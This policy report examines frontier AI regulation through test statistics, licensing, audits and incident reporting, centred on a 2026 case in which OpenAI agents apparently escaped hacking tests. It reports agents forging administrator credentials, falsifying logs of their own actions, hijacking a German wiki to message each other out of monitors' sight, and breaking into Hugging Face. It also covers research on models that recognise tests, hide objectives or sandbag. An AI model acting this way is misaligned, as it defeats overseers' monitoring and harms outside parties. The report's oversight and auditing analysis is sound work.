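Anthropic has drafted its own bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. By contrast, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

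### What a clean test proves

All three bills depend on evaluations, but an agent that passes one could still fail often once it is widely used. Suppose evaluators give an agent 3,000 tasks and it never tries to get round its restrictions. If the agent misbehaves with probability p on each task, its chance of getting through n tasks without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean tasks, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day.

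The calculation gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tasks without a failure, and an agent's task can last for hours. A limit of 0.1% may be acceptable when the failure is a chatbot giving a wrong date, but it is too high when the failure could be an agent breaking into a power company.

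The calculation also assumes a good deal:

- The tasks are independent of one another.
- They are a fair sample of what the agent will do in real use.
- The agent and its permissions stay the same after the test.
- The evaluators notice every failure.

Real tests often violate the first of these assumptions. If the 3,000 tasks are variations on 30 situations, and the agent behaves the same way in every variation, the evaluators have effectively run only 30 trials, and the ceiling is about 10%. OpenAI's agents were not independent for a different reason. They left each other notes, so one agent's discovery could change what many others did. Even with a low average failure rate, such agents could therefore run for weeks without trouble and then fail hundreds of times in an afternoon.

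Repeated attempts make a test easier to pass by chance. A model that fails 0.1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. If its developer can take the test 20 times, with fresh tasks each time, the chance of at least one clean run is about 64%. An authority should therefore require the developer to submit every run, not just the best one. Developers should fix faults and try again, but the authority then needs new tests that the developer has not used to find the fix.

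The most damaging problem is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Current models can regularly recognise tests. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 300 tasks provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the ceiling on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%, or 100,000 failures a day. The evaluators may have no reliable way to identify those 300 tasks. If the agent recognises every test, a clean run of any length provides no evidence about its failure rate in use.

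More realistic tests would help, as would a gradual release in which someone monitors the model's behaviour with a few customers first. The US government's limits on Mythos 5 could in principle have worked this way, since more than 100 organisations received the model before the general public did. But a staged release produces useful evidence only if the early users record what goes wrong. It also exposes them to the failures the authority is trying to measure, so it is a bad way to learn about catastrophic faults, though a reasonable one for small faults.

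### An FDA for frontier AI

Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that licensing should cover more than release. Smith divides the building of a frontier model into three stages that could each have their own licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A licence required only at release would come too late if someone had stolen the model during training.

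Smith would attach conditions on security, testing during and after training, and monitoring in use. Smith also accepts that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, that the government lacks experts and that bad rules could entrench a few powerful companies. Those were reasons to design a scheme carefully in January 2024, and they are still the main objections nearly three years later, when agents are breaking out of tests.

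Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA's history, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple version of it suits frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

A drug is a fixed chemical in a stated dose, but an AI product is hard to define when its developer keeps updating the model and other companies build on it. Drug trials look for known kinds of benefit and harm, whereas nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might do damage, let alone give each a probability. The risk from AI can also spread, for example when people copy a model or one system affects others. It is also unclear who should apply for approval, because many parties share the work, including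 the developer, the cloud company, the firm that adds tools and the deployer.

The objection about the product is strong against a single approval for "the model", but weaker against approval of a specified system. An authority could approve an agent with listed tools and permissions, and require a new application before the developer let it move money or create its own accounts. The authority could handle routine updates with change plans like the FDA's, but these would need more than an accuracy target, because an update that made an agent better at its job could also make it better at escaping a sandbox.

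Smith's separate licences partly address the objection about shared work. The spread of risk is harder to address, especially for open-weight models. An authority that regrets approving a hosted model can order the company to switch it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that many people have downloaded. A US licensing requirement also cannot stop a developer abroad from publishing such a model.

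When harms are uncertain, approval is less reliable because evaluators may test for the wrong thing, but releasing a system without review is also more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they want governments to learn from other kinds of regulation and improve their testing methods first. One reply is that reliable trials became routine for new drugs largely because, after 1962, the FDA would not let a company sell a drug without them. Governments that wait for mature tests before requiring any may therefore be waiting for evidence that developers have little reason to produce.

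Neel Guha and colleagues raised more practical doubts in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), which examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible. Licensing requires officials to decide which models need a licence and what standard they must meet, and experts agreed on neither. The licensing agency would compete with AI companies for scarce specialists. Large companies could afford the process more easily than small ones, and might shape the rules to suit themselves.

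A high threshold reduces the last problem, because few small companies can afford 10²⁶ operations. The agency could still come to depend on the companies it regulates. The reply about drug trials also leaves open what standard an agency should use now. If an agency approved models based on the tests available in 2026, it could give the public more confidence than the evidence justified, and developers might later cite the approval when someone tried to hold them responsible.

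The FDA analogy is more useful for dangerous experiments than for finished products. In the United States, a company generally needs the FDA's permission to test a high-risk device on patients, well before it applies to sell the device. AI developers could similarly need a licence to run highly capable agents on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. The developer would have to show that the agents had no route to the internet, that someone would respond to alerts at any hour, and that testing would stop after a breach. Inspectors could check the network and rehearse the shutdown without relying on the model's behaviour during tests.

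Inspectors could still miss a flaw that an agent later found. But they would not have needed to discover anything new on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI resumed testing despite its agents' earlier escapes. If a condition had required an inspector's agreement before testing restarted, OpenAI could not have made that decision alone.

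## Audits

A state inspector with a say over when hacking tests restart might have stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but an auditor normally has no such power. Auditors are mostly private firms or research groups that deliver an opinion, and the company they examine often chooses and pays them. The value of that opinion depends largely on the terms that the company, its customers and the law set before testing begins.

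### The stages of an audit

A legislature can require companies to buy an audit, a large customer can insist on one before signing a contract, and a board may want one for its own reassurance.

The parties then need criteria, because without them an auditor can describe a system but can't pass or fail it. For software that screens job applicants, the criterion might be a limit on the gap between men's and women's selection rates. For a frontier developer, it might be a promise about containment that the developer made in its own safety framework.

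The company then gives the auditor access, and the auditor runs tests, reads a sample of records and interviews staff. An auditor could test the screener by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name. An auditor could test a sandbox by running a harmless program that tries to reach a forbidden address, then timing how long anyone takes to respond.

The opinion should state what the auditor examined and what the auditor could not check. A finding of no problems is weak evidence after two days of chatting with a model, and much better evidence after two months with the company's logs. Someone also decides whether the opinion goes to the board, a regulator or the public. The company then has to correct the faults, and someone has to check that it did. This follow-up is the only stage that directly reduces harm, but a legislature can easily leave it out.

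### What the auditor may examine

Calls for audits often don't specify how much the auditor may examine, and developers have lobbied to limit it. Google, for example, told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) cite and dispute this claim in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and describe what an auditor can do with each kind of access.

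| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the auditor's inputs | Failures on test questions, and harmful answers that the auditor manages to provoke |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Failures that this information helps the auditor to find |
| White-box | The model's weights (its internal numbers), its activity as it runs, and permission to retrain it | Rare failures, hidden abilities, and some of what the model represents internally |
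| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Faults in data or method, and how the company dealt with earlier findings |

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to find inputs that make the system fail. With queries alone, the auditor has to guess or try a very large number of inputs. An auditor who is allowed to retrain the model can also estimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability often remains, and further training on a few examples can get the model to use it.

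Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. By asking the chatbot questions, the auditor can collect cases in which it pandered or didn't. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can also check whether anything in it distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one. If nothing does, the auditor has much better reason to think the answers don't depend on the user's politics.

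Neither querying GPT-5.6 Sol nor studying its weights would have uncovered the notes that agents at OpenAI left for each other in May 2026. An auditor would have needed OpenAI's logs and internal messages, including the advice in late June that the test did not need to be stopped. Access to company records is therefore separate from access to the model, and an auditor of loss-of-control risk probably needs the records more than the weights.

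The case for starting with black-box access, which only lets auditors query a system, is that it works on any system and carries less risk of a leak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that its results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The second claim is too strong for models that behave differently under test, but the first holds up well, because an auditor who has only read the company's documents has no direct evidence about the system.

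Developers worry that deeper access will leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, which they call "de facto white-box" access. They also suggest hosting auditors on the developer's premises, much as nuclear operators host the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors. For legal protection, they propose confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both routine in financial auditing. They add that a developer's employees may be a bigger risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

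### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City required audits of hiring software before any government required them of frontier developers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The auditor must not have helped build or operate the tool and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but may take a fee from either.

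The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that does best. Suppose a screener selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men:

- Women's selection rate: 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30
- Men's selection rate: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50
- Women's impact ratio: 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

The men's ratio is 1.0 by definition. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor makes these comparisons for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but not for age or disability.

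US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. By that rule, the screener would have had to select at least 40 of the women. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit under older anti-discrimination law.

The ratio can also hide bias or suggest it where there is none. It compares all applicants rather than equally qualified ones. If the women who applied were on average better qualified than the men, a screener could mark them down and still have a ratio of 1.0. A low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply, since selecting 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men also gives 0.6. The city's rules sometimes let an employer rely on an audit of other employers' data, so the published figure may describe a different group of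 applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The 373 employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law, because the duty applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can decide that a recruiter's opinion counts for more than the tool's score, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has reached that conclusion, uses no tool, or is ignoring the law, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

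An employer with a bad ratio also has a financial reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the fines can add up, but only if the city notices. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff in a discrimination suit that costs the employer far more.

The city rarely noticed non-compliance. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls were misdirected. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's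 staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Rejected applicants rarely know enough to file a complaint, so relying on complaints was never likely to work. An authority would have to look for violations itself, with staff who understood the tools.

Frontier AI laws avoid part of this difficulty. Only a few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and regulators mostly know who they are, so a developer could not easily escape an audit by keeping quiet. But a company could still get a bad result from a frontier audit and change nothing, as it can under Local Law 144.

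### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to find little wrong. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required heavily polluting plants to buy a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

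The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, so the plant could neither pick the auditor nor withhold the money. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for greater accuracy.

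Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the audit readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were inventing or adjusting numbers rather than just measuring badly.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported much more honestly for plants assigned to them at random than for plants that had hired them, so the difference came from the incentives, not from the firms' competence. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator.

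The experiment introduced random assignment, the common fund and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. That matters for anyone who wants to copy only the cheapest part. A common fund without repeat measurements would remove the auditor's reason to please the client but would not give a lazy auditor a reason to visit the plant.

The lesson about incentives should apply to AI, where companies also choose and pay their auditors. A state could charge each frontier developer a fee, use the fees to pay auditors, and assign the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few large developers and few teams able to examine a frontier model. Some of those teams depend on these developers for access, research funding or future jobs.

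Repeat measurements can verify only part of an AI audit. Just as a second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney, a second auditor can check the same firewall, count the same unanswered alerts or rerun a test on a saved copy of a model. But there is no accepted method for measuring whether a model has an objective that its developer did not intend. If two auditors disagree about that, a regulator may be unable to determine who is right.

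### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Researchers have tried to measure how well auditors can find a model's hidden objectives by planting one and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind, run mostly by researchers at Anthropic.

Developers often train a model with the help of a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, so a model can learn to give answers that score well instead of answers that serve the user. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do this deliberately, partly by giving it invented documents about the mistakes that reward models make. One supposed mistake was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the trained model added chocolate to recipes where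 it did not belong. The model also learned not to admit its objective when asked.

Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but the training data contained documents describing the mistakes the model was exploiting, which a team could find by searching the data well. An objective that arose by accident during training might not leave such evidence in the data.

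A larger experiment complicates the case for white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

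With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the model being examined, and needed no access to the weights. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but generally did worse than the best prompting tools. One, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

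These results are compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box method. But they show that access helps little without working tools and an auditor who can use them. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent sometimes neglected a useful tool, failed to separate evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from the right evidence. A stronger agent would probably do better, and far stronger ones existed by the end of 2026. But developers would also be auditing stronger models, which might be better at hiding things.

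The choice of method also affected which behaviours the agent found. With a collection of automatically generated test conversations, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using ordinary chat. It found a hidden concern with animal welfare more often using ordinary chat, in 60 runs compared with 37. An audit that uses a single method may therefore miss behaviours that another, equally cheap method would have found.

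Every model in *AuditBench* was hiding something, as was the one that Marks and colleagues used, so neither experiment could show how often auditors would wrongly flag a model that hid nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both models that hid their abilities and models that did not. The auditors misjudged most of the models that hid nothing, even after getting more access. The experiment had few models and only one team of auditors, so it can't provide an error rate, and it tested for hidden abilities, not hidden objectives.

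False positives matter because dangerous objectives may be rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 models have one, and that an auditor flags 58% of these but also 10% of the others. The 10% is invented, since nobody has measured the rate well. The auditor would flag 58 models correctly and 990 wrongly, so only about one flag in 18 would be right, and developers would soon learn to ignore them. Of the 8,952 models the auditor cleared, 42 would have a dangerous objective, so a clean opinion would reduce the chance that a model had one from 1% to about 0.5%. That reduction is nowhere near enough to justify relaxing the containment around a powerful agent.

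The auditors in these experiments also knew there was something to look for, an advantage they would lack in practice. In each case people had planted the behaviour, and no one yet knows whether an objective that a model acquired by itself would be easier or harder to find. For loss of control, auditing the developer's containment, monitoring and response to alerts is currently more dependable than auditing the model's intentions.

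### Audits of frontier developers

Illinois will be the first US state to require such audits, which large frontier developers there must undergo every year from 1 January 2028. The state sets no minimum safety standard, so the obvious criterion is the developer's own safety framework. An auditor using that criterion could find that a company broke a promise to isolate its hacking tests, but could not fault a company for never making that promise. This would still be an advance on California, which requires no regular audits.

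The incidents that yearly audits are supposed to prevent can develop between visits. At OpenAI, 72 days passed between the first known attempt by an agent to reach the internet and the security alert of 19 July. An auditor who had visited in April would have missed all of it, and the next visit would have come long after an inquiry by METR, an independent evaluation group. The April visit could still have been useful if the auditor had noticed that agents in different sandboxes shared a service, or that nobody was clearly responsible for stopping a test after an alert. Those weaknesses probably existed before any agent exploited them.

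Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI wants audits to state how much confidence they justify. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and has to take much of what the company says on trust, roughly as the better outside evaluations do now. At each higher level, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, they verify continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them, which might be good enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI, and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

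The levels would make it harder for a company to present a week of queries as a thorough audit, and they accurately place most current practice at the bottom of the scale. But they measure how far anyone can trust the auditor's findings, not how safe the company is. A customer or politician who read the level as a safety rating would be badly mistaken, because a developer could earn the highest level for an audit that found its containment was poor.

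Continuous verification suits loss-of-control risk much better than a yearly visit, because an auditor with live access to logs could have queried the agents' message board in May. But an auditor who monitors a company's systems every day, and helps to tune the alerts, will find it awkward to declare a year later that the monitoring was inadequate. Financial regulators restrict auditors from doing their clients' bookkeeping for the same reason.

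Gujarat's experience also suggests that, in the federal bills that rely on independent verification organisations, Congress should look closely at how a developer gets its verifier. If a developer can choose among several organisations, they may compete by being lenient, and under the MONITOR Act a lenient verifier could help a dangerous model win approval. Government evaluators, as in the draft SAFE AI Act, don't need a developer's repeat business, though they may hope to work for the developer later. The government would also need to pay them enough to keep them from leaving as soon as they have learned the work.

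### The White House's deadline for hiring auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), a company should have four layers of oversight under the accord: internal controls over its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

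On paper, the voluntary White House AI safety accord is fairly well suited to preventing loss of control. Its controls are to cover training as well as deployment, so they apply before a model is released, and they should ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, a board committee would review the auditors' reports and oversee fixes for any faults. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

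A task force called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force oversees the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump announced it on 4 October, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the task force, and he and the national cyber director run its working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, partly about "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

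On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates, which the White House published that evening in a statement on X. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, announce a timetable for its technical controls and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the statement as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under the accord, however, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The difference may just be loose drafting, but if the companies take the statement literally, their auditors could end up doing the monitoring that they are supposed to judge.

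The minimum internal standards are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so a company may hire an auditor before deciding what the auditor should measure it against. In the meantime, an auditor could borrow criteria, such as those in the framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025. AIUC developed it with several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American businesses. The companies will also only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January, when most auditors will barely have started.

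Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. None of the published commitments mentions what access the auditors will get or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a short round of query-only tests to be run later, and then keep the results to itself.

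## Incident reports and investigations

A yearly audit can easily miss an escape that begins and ends between visits. Incident reporting is meant to cover such cases by requiring a company to tell an authority soon after something goes wrong. The first serious test of these rules was an incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026. California officials concluded that their state's law did not require a report, while two legal scholars think EU law did.

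### From detection to correction

A reporting system needs people to complete seven steps:

1. Detection: somebody notices that something has gone wrong.
2. Classification: the company decides whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident.
3. Report: the company tells the authority before a deadline.
4. Triage: the authority decides which reports need urgent attention.
5. Investigation: someone establishes what happened and why.
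6. Correction: the company fixes the cause.
7. Sharing: other companies with the same weakness, and anyone in danger, learn about it.

The people who detect an incident are often outside the company that caused it. KQED reported that Hugging Face discovered and stopped the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. But the company usually decides alone whether an event qualifies as a reportable incident, and it has an interest in the answer. If it decides that the event does not qualify, the authority may never hear of it and so be unable to check the decision.

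### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of Union law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not cover near misses, so an incident in which an agent almost shuts down a power station is not reportable.

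The European Commission's 2025 consultation draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, takes a broad view of indirect harm. One example is a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, so the employer never considers them. But the draft limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to significant interference on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action. Wrongly rejecting one applicant probably would not be reportable, but marking down hundreds of women would be.

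Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the vendor of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. It must also investigate and correct the fault. Before telling the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Once told, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. For the hiring screener, detection is the weak point, because the reporting period does not start until someone has compared men's and women's results. Article 73 will probably not bind the screener's vendor before December 2027, when the other high-risk duties begin.

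Under Article 55(1)(c), which has applied since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the deadline in days, which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* counts from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, Code of Practice |
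|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Breach of EU law that harms people across several member states | 2 days, if also a serious incident | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

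These are outer limits, and a first report may be incomplete. Under the Code, the developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root-cause analysis that covers the model's output, the inputs that led to it and the safeguards that failed. Developers must also collect relevant information before an incident happens, because logs may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of it.

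The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident that the developer is already reporting. This commitment therefore does not require a developer with no serious incidents to report its near misses, however many it has had.

### Critical safety incidents in three US states

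California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out, it has four categories:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
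- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Under the theft category, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report it until someone was hurt, even if the model was the most capable in the world.

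California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York's law will allow 72 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. This starting point is better than California's, which would let a developer argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished a long internal review. In both states the limit falls to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury (for New York, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

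An incident report in California need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. It can pass developers' reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The statute does not mention warning a company under attack by a stray agent. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary without companies' names.

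### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

The July intrusion hurt nobody and caused losses far below $1 billion, so the three categories that require harm did not apply, and only deception remained. Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each part of the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the intrusion was arguably not reportable.

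Outsiders were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, published an outside inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents found ways to falsify the records of their own actions and used them in about 7% of the transcripts. In the cases the researchers saw, the falsifications were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the program they thought would score them, not OpenAI's staff.

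The agents probably used deceptive techniques against their developer. A developer could argue that deceiving a scoring program is just cheating on a test, but people and monitoring tools at OpenAI also rely on those transcripts, so falsifying them weakens monitoring whatever the agent's purpose. OpenAI also reports that agents forged administrator credentials on 13 July, which is a deceptive way to get past a control.

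The definition excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. This exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking against set targets in a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would falsify records or attack another company.

Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. The agents were seeking information to help them pass a test, which is far less serious than killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. But the state's definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, if the potential harm is large enough, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The statute does not specify how much risk an event must reveal or what baseline to use, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

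California decided that no report was due. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside researchers published their findings 16 days later. The case for a report is stronger now than it was at the hearing, but still uncertain.

Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the definition requires a developer to report only if it already knows whether a model deceived it and how dangerous that was. Officials need the report to find those things out. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also thinks the law is too narrow. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener regrets Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a broader bill. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen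 SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The EU rules fit the intrusion better. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion.

The Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks, and the intrusion was one. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model already on sale was directly involved.

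The same facts suggest how a later incident could fall outside the duty. If only the unreleased research model had been involved, Article 55 might not have applied. A developer could also point out that the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. If a break-in caused no serious harm to property and no large-scale breach of people's rights, a developer that had not signed the Code might have a good argument that the break-in was not a serious incident.

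### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, in roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, and none of the monitoring in place had caught it. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it, and called it a case of misalignment.

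The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, although the agents had stolen nothing and nobody had shown any measurable harm. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI may have treated the takeover as a cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline, or decided that reporting was safer than explaining later why it had not. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI filed it only after disclosing the incident publicly, it probably missed every deadline in the Code that could have applied.

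The filing suggests that a company under scrutiny may report more than the strict definition requires. The filing is weak evidence that reporting gives early warning, since the agents had been using the wiki for two months before anyone outside noticed. A duty to report within five days of becoming aware of an incident does not help if the company has not noticed it.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

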